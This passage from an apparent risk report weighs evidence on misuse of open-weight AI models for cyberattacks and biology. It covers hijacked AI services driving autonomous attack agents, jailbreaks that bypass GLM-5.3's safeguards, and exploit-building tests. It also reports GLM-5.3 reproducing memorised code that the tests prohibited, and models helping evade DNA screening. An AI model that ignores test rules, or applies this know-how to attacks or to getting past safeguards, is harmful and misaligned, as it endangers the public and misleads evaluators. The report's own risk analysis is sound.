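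Some attackers avoid both the cost and the record by stealing access. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, reports that the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service and received more than 127,000 requests. One visitor sent complete instructions for an agent that would scan for targets, steal databases and install cryptocurrency-mining software, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person. The agent would have used whichever model answered, open or closed, at the owner's expense.

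This substitution makes a count of open-model misuse hard to interpret. Some of these users would have turned to a closed model if no open one had existed, so the count overstates the marginal risk. The delays before misuse probably also overstate how long attackers need. A criminal who is content with ChatGPT has no reason to set up Llama, so the delay before he does mostly reflects his satisfaction with ChatGPT rather than any difficulty with Llama. That part of the delay could disappear if closed services get stricter or open models get good enough, even if attackers become no more skilled. CopyCop's move to its own machines is an early example.

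Misuse of open-weight models is also harder to trace. A 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues), issued between the yearly editions, cites analyses that found numerous open-weight models retrained for harmful tasks or to disable safeguards. There are far more of these models than documented attacks with them. Some of the difference must come from models that people downloaded but didn't use, and some from attacks that nobody traced.

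### What the intervals show

The delays in the table are upper bounds.

| Model and release | Documented use | Delay at most | Harm on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February to November 2019 | None found | – | None |
| GPT-J, June 2021 | GPT-4chan, by June 2022 | 12 months | 30,000 posts, many abusive |
| GPT-J, June 2021 | WormGPT, June 2023 | 24 months | No known victims |
| Llama 2, July 2023 | ChatBIT, June 2024 | 11 months | None |
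| Llama 3, April 2024 | CopyCop, by September 2025 | 17 months | Fake news, effect unknown |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, November 2024 | LameHug, July 2025 | 8 months | Attempted spying |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Tricks shared by criminals, February 2025 | 2 weeks | None |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro, after 1 December 2025 | Hong Kong servers, June 2026 | 7 months | Stolen government and company data |

(DeepSeek's newest model on 1 December 2025 was still V3.2, so version 4 must have come out later, and the seven months are a cautious maximum.)

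The delays seem to shrink over time, but this is partly because developers release models more often. In 2021 GPT-J had few rivals and stayed useful for years, so it could still be misused for the first time two years after its release. By 2026 the main Chinese developers were releasing new versions every few months. A hacker who always uses the latest DeepSeek model will therefore never be more than a few months behind a release, even if his methods haven't changed in two years. He can switch to a new version in the time it takes to change the model's name in a settings file. The shorter delays may also partly reflect the fact that more investigators were looking by then, and looking specifically for AI.

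How soon an attack becomes public depends heavily on luck. Investigators found the Zhuhai hacker, the Hong Kong servers and the Chinese seller of hacking software because files in each case had been left publicly readable. Poireault (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*, dates Unit 42's publication to 30 July, twelve weeks after the session it describes. A more careful attacker who ran a model on his own machine would not have been exposed in July, and quite possibly never would have been. The record therefore overrepresents careless attackers and those who used somebody else's servers.

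The evidence on serious harm is even more limited. The documented cases include data theft and propaganda but no disaster. Until 2025, the most obvious reason is that the models were weak, and in most cases they did work that the attackers could have done themselves. After that the reason is less certain, because the models were improving quickly and the attackers who used them were often professionals who would not have advertised a success. Lawfare describes one such group, SilkParasite, as the first compelling example of a competent espionage team that has made AI part of its routine. The group used AI to write more kinds of malware, with the same discipline as before, so that it would lose less if one were exposed. An attack by such a group would look like an ordinary break-in to the victim.

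### How far to trust an attribution

The strength of an attribution depends on the evidence investigators had. LameHug's code contained the name of the model it called, and the Zhuhai hacker's settings and logs contained the name DeepSeek, so those identifications are about as strong as any can be. The link between WormGPT and GPT-J is much weaker because it rests on claims about a product by people with something to sell. The name WormGPT also soon stopped identifying a particular model. In June 2025 researchers at the security company Cato Networks found that later services called WormGPT ran on Grok, a closed model from xAI, and on Mixtral, an open-weight one from the French company Mistral, as Information Security Buzz reported.

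Investigators often have only the finished attack to examine. Google announced its first case of a criminal using an exploit for a previously unknown flaw that it believes was developed with AI, and said that finding the exploit early may have prevented a mass attack. Even when there is evidence that AI helped write the code, the code rarely shows which model was used. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, points out that users of open weights can switch off any watermark (a hidden mark in a model's output) and keep no record of what they ran.

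Doubts also get lost when others repeat a finding. TeamT5's researchers said that DeepSeek was one of several models the hackers had used and that they couldn't always tell which one. The OECD's incident database lists the case as *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026), and its AI-written summary states that the hackers doubled their attacks "by integrating the AI model DeepSeek". Someone who calculates delays from such a database would treat a guess about the model and an unproven cause as facts.

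Even a correct attribution may be too vague to show how soon after release the misuse occurred. "DeepSeek" covers several generations of models since 2024, and the delay must be measured from the release of a specific one. None of the attacks that TeamT5 described to Bloomberg came with a version number, so the delay can't be calculated for any of them.

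## Hacking tests: what earlier open models could not do

Most attackers in the documented cases used language models for supporting work, such as researching targets, writing propaganda and producing small scripts. Controlled tests help explain why, since until mid-2026 open-weight models could do many of the separate tasks in a cyberattack but seldom completed a whole one. GLM-5.3 has now done so repeatedly in laboratory tests, but these vary a lot in how much of a real attack they include.

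### From a flaw to a break-in

An attacker first chooses a target and looks for a way in, which might be a stolen password, a careless employee or a flaw in the target's software. To use a flaw, the attacker needs an exploit and a way to get it to the victim, such as a web page the victim opens. The exploit usually gives control of a single program or an unimportant machine, so the attacker then has to gain wider permissions, move to other machines and find something valuable, preferably before anyone notices. Criminals also have to turn what they find into money, by selling it or demanding a ransom.

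Small error rates matter because an attack can fail at any step. If a job takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it will finish the job only 36% of the time. If it notices and repairs half of its mistakes, that rises to 60%. A model can therefore be a good programming assistant and a poor hacker, since the programmer will catch many of its errors.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that finding a flaw and building an exploit for it are also separate abilities. The first sign of a flaw is often an input that crashes the program. To take control, the attacker has to make the program fail in a precise way that runs the attacker's own instructions, despite protections against this.

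In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) compared how often Anthropic's closed models could crash software with how often they could exploit it, with safeguards turned off where the public models had them. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview caused fairly similar numbers of crashes, but Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting the flaws. The models were given the published fixes for 18 flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs programs in web pages. Opus 4.8 caused the right crash for 11 flaws and built working exploits for two, while Mythos Preview caused 14 crashes and built eight exploits. On 21 flaws in the core of Windows, Opus 4.8 caused 15 crashes and never gained full control, while Mythos Preview caused 18 and gained full control eight times.

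This work was slow for human experts. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 publicly disclosed flaws took a month or more to exploit. The WannaCry ransomware spread around the world in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released the fix. Defenders had come to rely on such delays when planning their updates.

### What the earlier models lacked

Before GLM-5.3, open-weight models could not reliably build exploits, keep a long task on course or recover from failed attempts. The strongest also needed expensive hardware, and software to connect them to hacking tools.

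Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI retrained the model to be as good at hacking as it could make it, to find out how dangerous an open-weight model could become if misused. It called this malicious fine-tuning. The model practised on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. Even after this training, it did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level of hacking risk. Few attackers could have matched OpenAI's computing power or knowledge of its own model, so the result is more reassuring than a test of the unmodified model would have been. But it applies only to the training methods of 2025, and anyone who kept the weights can try again with newer methods.

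Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was considerably better. The security company Irregular ran the 750-billion-parameter model on its own machines and reported in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that it did best on short, well-defined tasks. It solved three tasks that required several steps, detailed debugging and a change of plan when the first approach failed. So it had some ability to recover from errors, but was weaker on long attack scenarios and open-ended research.

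The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with building exploits, so refusals don't explain the model's limits in hacking. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* placed GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro only four to seven months behind closed models in hacking ability.

ExploitBench shows more precisely where GLM-5.2 stopped. According to Anthropic, the test uses 41 known flaws, since fixed, in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, a model can earn up to 16 points for 16 abilities, grouped into five tiers, that an attacker needs on the way to full control. Because models get credit for partial progress, the score separates those that can start an exploit from those that can finish one.

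Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, ran the test on three models and published the results on 30 October 2026. The table gives the institute's figures as they appear in a Japanese news story, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

| Model | Average score out of 16 | Flaws taken to the middle tier or beyond | Flaws taken to the top tier |
|---|---|---|---|
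| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 3.37 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 5.22 | 19 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 8.34 | 31 | 8 |

In an earlier run, GLM-5.2 scored above zero on 37 of the 41 flaws but never reached the top tier. GLM-5.3 reached the top tier on eight flaws, and on seven of them it could run arbitrary code. The institute confirmed this by running the code the model submitted, so a written description of an attack would not have been enough.

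### What GLM-5.3 did in the tests

Z.ai's own results show a similar jump. KrASIA, a business news site, reports that the ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 to 54.4% for GLM-5.3. Both use the same base model (the product of the first and most expensive stage of training), so the improvement came from later training. This suggests that GLM-5.2's weights already held much of the potential, and that an outsider with good enough training methods might have drawn some of it out. A published model's abilities may therefore not be fixed at release.

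According to company figures cited in a Reuters story by Baptista and Chen, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched Anthropic's closed Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was behind it at turning them into attacks. Z.ai considered its model weaker at deep exploitation and at complete operations. Developers have commercial reasons to advertise a model's strength and regulatory reasons to play down its danger, so it helps that others have tested GLM-5.3 too.

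Anthropic, a competitor, found a smaller difference from an earlier Mythos model. Fasano and colleagues got 50 working browser exploits from GLM-5.3 in 410 attempts, against 56 from Mythos Preview. If both models had the same number of attempts, a difference of six could easily be chance. An attacker needs only one success, and ten independent attempts at GLM-5.3's rate of about one in eight would give a 73% chance of at least one exploit. Real attempts aren't independent, because some flaws are much easier than others. In the Firefox experiment by Xiao and colleagues, for example, Mythos Preview crashed the program in all 50 trials for seven of the 18 flaws. Repeated attempts on a hard flaw would therefore help less than the calculation implies, while an attacker might exploit an easy one on the first or second try.

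In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. It scored about 9.8 out of 16 on ExploitBench, compared with 8.70 in Z.ai's own results and 8.34 in the Japanese institute's. CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each flaw, whereas the Japanese institute normally made one, so the three results are closer than they appear. Z.ai isn't the only company making progress. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did better than GLM-5.2 in preliminary tests by the UK and US institutes, and CAISI reports that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive operations.

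All these exploit tests cover a single stage of an attack. Irregular tested longer sequences with 13 scenarios based on real incidents, in which a model had to choose a route through a simulated network, complete steps that depended on each other and recover from failures. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 refused none of the scenarios and completed three at least once. The model used its first foothold to reach internal services, worked across several machines, and wrote and repaired its own tools to get the data out. Irregular had not seen an open-weight model do this well before, though it had seen closed models make similar progress, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

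Three out of 13 is a minority, and we can't tell much from "at least once" about how often the model would succeed again. Reliability matters more here than in exploit building, since an intruder who fails inside a real network may not get a second chance. But someone who attacks hundreds of companies doesn't need to succeed at any particular one.

The model's own safeguards would be easy to bypass. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues bypassed them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, which failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Cost wouldn't stop many people either. The Japanese institute estimated that running GLM-5.3 on all 41 flaws costs $679 in total, or about $17 each, at an online service's prices. An attacker who rents access doesn't need a server full of expensive chips, but gives up the privacy of running the model at home.

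### Epoch's patch-gap experiment

Epoch AI's work on Firefox is the test that comes closest to a complete attack on ordinary users. Mozilla develops the browser in public, so a security fix can appear in the published code before users receive it. Anyone who reads the fix can try to work out the flaw and attack people still running the old version. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this without human expertise at each step.

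In the test, GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when each Firefox version came out. It had to make a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded, without a click or a download. It succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and a successful attack on each version cost about $1,000 in computing. With that kind of access, a real attacker could also take saved passwords and the files that keep a user logged in to websites.

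The experiment required the abilities that earlier open models lacked. In one attempt, GLM-5.3 used a newly published fix to gain some control over Firefox's memory, but the browser's other protections still kept it from reaching the file. It then diagnosed crashes, dropped approaches that failed and added stages to the attack until it worked.

Six successes out of six is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because the successes were not independent. All the attacks on the most recent versions also needed the same second flaw, which was not publicly known, to get past Firefox's protections, so a single repair could affect several of them. Epoch reported this flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October in Firefox 159. Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make later attacks of the same kind more difficult. Unless GLM-5.3 can find another flaw to replace it, its success rate against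 newer versions could be much lower.

The $1,000 also excludes most of what Epoch spent. Using the model against Firefox cost Epoch more than $100,000 in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment, or at least $16,000 for each of the six versions. An attacker starting from nothing might have to pay for a good part of the preparation, though probably less than a research team that is also studying how the model behaves. Someone who already has a working setup would pay around $1,000 for the next version. If that person shared or sold the setup, the price would fall for everyone else too, much as it did when skilled users of image generators posted their adapted models.

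Epoch published its results on 30 October, eleven weeks after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and less than eleven weeks after the weights became available. A team with similar skill and money could therefore go from a new model to working browser attacks in less than three months, and perhaps much faster, since Epoch also had to write up its work and deal with Mozilla. The timing doesn't show how many criminal groups have comparable skill and money.

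Epoch described the task to the model as a security exercise, but the activity was otherwise indistinguishable from a real attacker's. Neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting the model refused or blocked it.

Similar attacks on Chrome failed, though Epoch spent about $100,000 on computing for them too. This is some evidence that strong software defences still work against GLM-5.3, but Ament and colleagues caution that better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might change the outcome. They mention Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due out in early November.

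A 2026 summary of Anthropic's work on the French news site Le Fil IA, which software wrote and published without human review, appears to contradict Epoch's result. It states that Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, assembled a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40. The two results may not conflict, because attacking an old flaw or one component of Chrome is far easier than attacking the complete, current browser, which Epoch attempted. The summary doesn't make clear which kind of attack Anthropic tested, so the $20.40 is a poor guide to the cost of attacking people who keep Chrome up to date.

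Both browsers now release updates every week. Suppose a fix becomes public seven days before the next update and an attacker needs two days to build the exploit. The attacker then has five days to use it, plus however long people take to restart their browsers. This period is much longer for software updated monthly, and it may last years for medical devices or factory equipment.

### What the tests leave out

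Most of these tests begin after a weakness has been found. The Center for AI Safety's *ExploitGym and ExploitBench* explains that they give the model access to a computer running software the testers know is vulnerable. Real attackers have to find out which potential victims run that software, and which version and settings they use. The Zhuhai hacker's DeepSeek agent failed at this stage because the vulnerable servers it had found required a login.

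Attackers also have to reach the victim. Epoch's web page would have done nothing until somebody visited it with the right version of Firefox. Attackers can send links, buy advertisements or take over a popular website, but each of these takes time or money and gives someone another chance to notice. ExploitBench omits even more of a real attack, because it runs Chrome's JavaScript engine on its own. The Japanese institute warns that controlling the engine is not enough to escape the browser's other protections or take over the computer.

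None of the results measures success against security staff who are trying to stop the attack. Irregular's scenarios include realistic networks and dependent steps, but an employee in a real company may notice a strange login and disconnect the machine. The browser tests are closer to real conditions, because an attacker can install Firefox at home and fail repeatedly without alerting anyone. Someone moving through a company's network has to practise on the target, where any mistake can reveal the intrusion. Irregular's three completed scenarios are therefore weaker evidence about real attacks than Epoch's six browser versions, even though they cover more of the attack sequence.

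None of the tests covers turning access into money. A criminal with stolen files still needs a buyer or a frightened victim, and a way to be paid that police can't easily trace. Saxe describes an underground economy of people who sell access to hacked systems, trade in attack tools and move the proceeds, and argues that no single task limits most of it. If so, cheaper exploits alone may increase crime less than the test scores suggest. But criminals can also use this economy to buy the steps that the model can't do. The missing steps are therefore a serious obstacle for a beginner but a minor one for an established gang, which already has customers and suppliers.

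### Whether the scores are a floor

Skilled attackers can probably get more out of GLM-5.3 than the testers did. The best evidence comes from the Japanese institute's tests. In the first, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, well below its predecessor's 2.80. Staff checked the records and found that the model had never submitted anything for grading on 32 of the 41 flaws. They changed three settings that controlled how the testing software handled the model's reasoning, and the score rose to 8.34 with no change to the model itself. The institute couldn't say how much each setting had contributed, and it warned that failing to see an ability in a test doesn't prove that the model lacks it.

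If the institute had published its first result, GLM-5.3 would have looked harmless. The mistake was easy to spot because a new model had scored so much lower than an old one. A setting that lowered the score by only a third might have gone unnoticed. The tests also mostly measured what the model could do alone, whereas attackers can retrain it, give it more time or step in when it gets stuck. In the Zhuhai case, the human did better than his agent, and the two together might manage attacks that neither would complete alone.

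Critics can reply that the test conditions overstate the model's ability. The flaws in ExploitBench are public, so GLM-5.3 may have seen explanations, repairs or even finished exploits during training. In a separate test, Irregular had it look for flaws that researchers had planted in open-source programs. Remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, sometimes as an early clue and sometimes as support for a finding the model had already made. Pogorelec reports that the model repeatedly reproduced memorised code in further tests that prohibited doing so. A remembered answer is just as useful to a real attacker, but remembering the original version of a program is little help with a flaw that nobody has described.

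Memory is a much less likely explanation for the Firefox results. Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, and the fixes date from the weeks before each release in September and October, so the model is very unlikely to have seen them in training. The remaining objection is that skilled people spent a lot of money preparing the experiment. That is a good reason to doubt that an amateur could have repeated it in the autumn of 2026, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a professional group could have.

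The two arguments apply to different tasks. Published scores are best read as a minimum for building exploits against software that an attacker can install and study in private, because practice is easy and each improvement in tools or training raises the result. A laboratory score for complete intrusions into defended networks, however, could be well above the success rate that attackers would achieve.

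## Biology tests: how far open models help

Open-weight models now score higher than typical human experts on written questions about laboratory biology, but it is much less certain that they help people do the laboratory work. In the largest trial so far, beginners with the best closed models of mid-2025 completed the main sequence of tasks no more often than beginners with only the internet. Nobody has publicly documented a biological attack that used an open-weight model, and the trial results partly explain why.

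### Why the chain is longer than in hacking

Someone who wants to cause harm with biology has to choose an agent, obtain it, produce enough of it, keep it in a usable form and deliver it to people. The OpenAI study *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) used two tests whose questions follow these five stages. A language model can supply knowledge for all five and help plan the work, but it can't provide the materials, equipment or manual skill.

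Mistakes also set a beginner back further than they do in hacking. A hacker practising at home can try again within minutes, while a beginner whose cell culture dies has lost days of work and some supplies, often without learning why it died. Some mistakes could infect the person who makes them. The work also leaves traces outside the computer, since the attacker has to buy materials from suppliers who may ask questions.

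Much of the debate is about tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to write down and that people usually learn by doing the work. If an attack depends on tacit knowledge, even a model trained on every textbook may be of limited use to a beginner.

### The planning studies of 2024

The earliest controlled studies tested planning only. In 2024 RAND, a US research institute, asked small teams to play attackers planning a biological attack, some with the internet and a language model and others with only the internet. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies, RAND had 15 teams and found no significant uplift (p = 0.64). If the model had made no difference, chance alone would have produced a gap at least that large 64% of the time.

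OpenAI ran a similar comparison the same year, in which biology experts and students did written tasks with or without GPT-4. Those with the model did slightly better, but not by enough to rule out chance.

These results were reasonable evidence about the models of the time, although a test with only 15 teams could easily have missed a moderate effect. They provide little evidence about today's models, which are far stronger, and none about whether anyone could have carried out the plans.

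### Training gpt-oss for the worst case

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI applied its malicious fine-tuning to biology as well as hacking. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with skilled AI engineers, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests until it almost never refused. They also trained it to search the web while working on biology problems, and gave it extra practice at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions, where it fell furthest short of experts.

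The retrained model did well on knowledge but poorly on practical diagnosis, scoring below experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols even after the extra practice. It passed OpenAI's estimate of expert performance on long written answers about biological threats. The released version scored zero on that test because it refused to answer. The retrained model beat OpenAI's closed o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge and did worse than o3 on the company's other three tests.

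The model was usually the best of the open-weight models, but not by much. It was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 on protocol errors. It was clearly better than the others only on a new test of troubleshooting. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the model scored about the same as o3 on these and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

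OpenAI's safety advisers reviewed this work and concluded that the model did not reach "High" capability, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI gives that rating to models that can meaningfully help beginners create known biological threats, beyond the help they could get elsewhere. In the 2026 conference version of the study, Wallace and colleagues wrote that the net new harm from the release was limited.

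That conclusion about marginal risk is well supported. If anything, the comparison overstates the risk gpt-oss added, because OpenAI did not give the rival models the same harmful training. For the same reason, the study underestimates what an attacker could have done with the open-weight models of 2025 as a group. Wallace and colleagues also warn that small increases can add up over several releases.

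They also found that gpt-oss did as well on biology tests as the closed o4-mini, although OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's early training. This is a little discouraging for the idea of making open models safer by limiting what they learn, though halving a dataset is a much weaker measure than removing it.

### When closed models triggered safeguards

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, stricter protections it had reserved for models that might help with biological weapons. In the company's own trial, participants planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored 2.53 times as high with Opus 4 as without it, and 1.70 times as high with the smaller Sonnet 4. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that Anthropic's trials contributed to the stricter rating, but note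 that earlier studies of this kind were extremely small, some with eight to ten participants. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as its first model with High biological capability.

Both decisions were precautions. Bengio and colleagues explain that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help beginners. The dates therefore mark when companies could no longer rule out such help, which may be well before any beginner could have succeeded.

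Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) provides the best evidence on whether open-weight models have caught up. Reflection, which develops open-weight models, tested its new Beam model and 12 others on newer versions of SecureBio's four tests. Three of the tests list four to ten statements per question, and a model must pick every correct one and no wrong one, so guessing rarely works. The fourth asks for written answers, which other AI models grade. The table's last column gives a score at or slightly above that of typical experts, most of whom answered only questions in their own field.

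| Test | Best open-weight model | Its score | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | Kimi K3 | 59.3% | 33% |
| Advanced biology, written answers | Kimi K3 | 47.9% | 14% |
| Virology, text only | GLM-5.2 | 56.4% | 21.1% |
| Human pathogens | Beam | 61% | 31% |

All 13 models beat the expert reference on human pathogens, with the lowest scoring 48.3%. That matters more than Beam's first place on its own developer's chart, which means little because five models finished within a point of each other.

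Reflection tested no closed models, so its results can only be compared indirectly with 2025's closed models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that o3 scored 43.8% on the original virology test and virologists scored 22.1%. Experts scored almost the same on the newer version, which suggests it is about equally hard. If so, GLM-5.2 and at least five other open-weight models have surpassed o3 on virology questions. But OpenAI had rated o3 below High. Open-weight models have probably also matched Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, the models that did trigger safeguards, but Reflection's results can't confirm this.

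The open-weight models with these scores lack comparable protection. SecureBio has a set of 398 high-risk requests that it thinks a model should refuse from the general public. Three of the 13 models refused more than 60% of them, and the other ten refused at most 36%. Users can remove the refusals even from the three stricter models.

Reflection also tested computer tasks related to obtaining DNA. Eleven of the 13 models solved every problem in a DNA-design exercise at least once in three tries. The models scored lower when asked to get past the screening that suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. The best average score, graded by a jury of AI models, was 46%, and nobody placed a real order. Screening therefore remains a useful obstacle, but a model can help with more of the "materials" step than one might expect, given that it can't do physical work.

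### Beginners at a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested how much models help people with work that needs no laboratory. They gave 57 beginners difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Beginners who could use several leading closed models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with an expert comparison, the beginners with models beat experts who had no AI. About 90% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

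The models often scored higher alone than the beginners did with their help. A beginner might ask the wrong question, or replace a model's correct answer with a wrong one. People should make fewer of these mistakes as they get used to the tools, so this part of the gap may not last.

Reflection's own trial with people is much less informative. Twenty participants without a science background had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus, half with Beam and half with Kimi K3. An expert gave 17 of the 20 plans a zero. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but most of that gap came from one person who scored 56. Reflection concluded that neither model gives beginners material help. The low scores are mildly reassuring, but the trial had no group without a model, so it couldn't measure uplift over the internet alone. Five hours is also a short time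 for a beginner.

### Beginners in a laboratory

Two small laboratory studies in 2025 were inconclusive. An Anthropic trial with eight people found no evidence that its model helped. In a pilot with ten people, the group with AI did better, but the pilot was too small to show whether AI was the reason.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a far larger trial, which the research organisation Active Site ran from June to August 2025. Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The models were the best from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with their safety filters off. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, where their only training was in safety and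 some general use of AI.

The tasks used a harmless gene-therapy virus to model how a virus could be produced from its known genetic sequence. The main measure was whether a participant could grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce the virus. Four of the participants with models (5.2%) did all three, compared with five of those with only the internet (6.6%).

With so few successes, the main result is compatible with anything from a large hindrance to a large benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had chosen the number of participants by assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would succeed. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

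Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. People with models also got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. Hong and colleagues chose the combined analysis after seeing the low success rates, so it deserves less weight than a planned one, but it agrees with the step-by-step results. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also describes a positive trend that was not statistically significant. Overall, the results suggest that these models probably helped only a little.

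Participants with and without access to AI models both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos can show healthy cells or clean technique. Over the eight weeks, participants with access came to think less of the models, while those without it became more convinced that they were at a disadvantage.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) dispute many readers' view that the trial proved tacit knowledge protects the public. They reviewed the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right pieces from a list, which is computer work, before joining them in the laboratory. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right pieces, but many of them had requested several and then used the wrong ones.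 Only 29 had the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded.

The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore up to 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the original count. Many of the failures happened before hand skill mattered, and the models' wrong advice contributed to them. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

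This is a strong argument against treating the 2025 result as permanent. However, the 41% may be too high for beginners in general, because the people who chose correctly were probably also more careful or better at laboratory work. With better advice, more people would reach the laboratory work, but a smaller share of them might succeed.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques within weeks without a teacher, but needs weeks to months to run a whole procedure reliably and years to diagnose failures that nobody has documented. They argue that the simplest routes to harm require only the basic skills. In the trial, more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which supports them on single skills. But only nine of 153 people completed the main sequence in eight weeks, which shows how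 much harder it is to combine those skills.

Newer laboratory evidence will take time. The trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. By then, the developers had released newer models. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends repeating such trials every six months, and Reflection says it has begun work on its own laboratory trials.

### Why there has been no known attack

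The trials are evidence against concluding from the lack of attacks that models don't help. They are also evidence against concluding from the test scores that models help a great deal and that the world has been lucky.

Written tests overstate how much models help beginners in a laboratory. People using models of the same generation were about four times as accurate at a computer as people without them, but perhaps only 1.4 times as likely to succeed at laboratory work. The two studies measured different things, but the gap is too large to dismiss. Experts write test questions in precise terms and leave out the messiness of real laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduces a test built on raw experimental data, says that existing tests may miss the ambiguity of failed experiments and conflicting observations.

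The trials also support the explanation that physical steps are missing. About 94% of Active Site's participants failed to complete the main sequence, even though they had a stocked laboratory that someone else had paid for and no need for secrecy. They also didn't have to obtain anything dangerous, produce it in quantity or deliver it, as a real attacker would. No trial has measured how much a model helps with the whole process.

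Long preparation is plausible too, but the evidence for it is weaker. Eight weeks was too short for most beginners, and the trial didn't measure how many would have succeeded in a year. The strongest open-weight models date from 2026, and someone who started learning when GLM-5.2 came out in the middle of that year might still be practising. The lack of reported misuse since then is therefore very weak evidence about people who need long preparation.

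The trials don't measure how many people attempt misuse, because the participants were volunteers with no wish to harm anyone. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that Anthropic has acknowledged that some users asked its models how to make dangerous pathogens. Asking is far short of making an attempt, and some of those users may have been students or merely curious. But the number of attempts could matter more than anything the tests measure. Suppose ten people a year make a serious attempt and one in 200 succeeds. There would be one success every 20 years on average. If models doubled the success rate, there would be one every ten years, and a year or two without a success would be unsurprising in either case. A later section covers this calculation in full.

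Attempts could also stay hidden, since someone who fails in private may never be noticed. A large outbreak would be hard to miss, so the lack of one is good evidence that nobody has succeeded on that scale.

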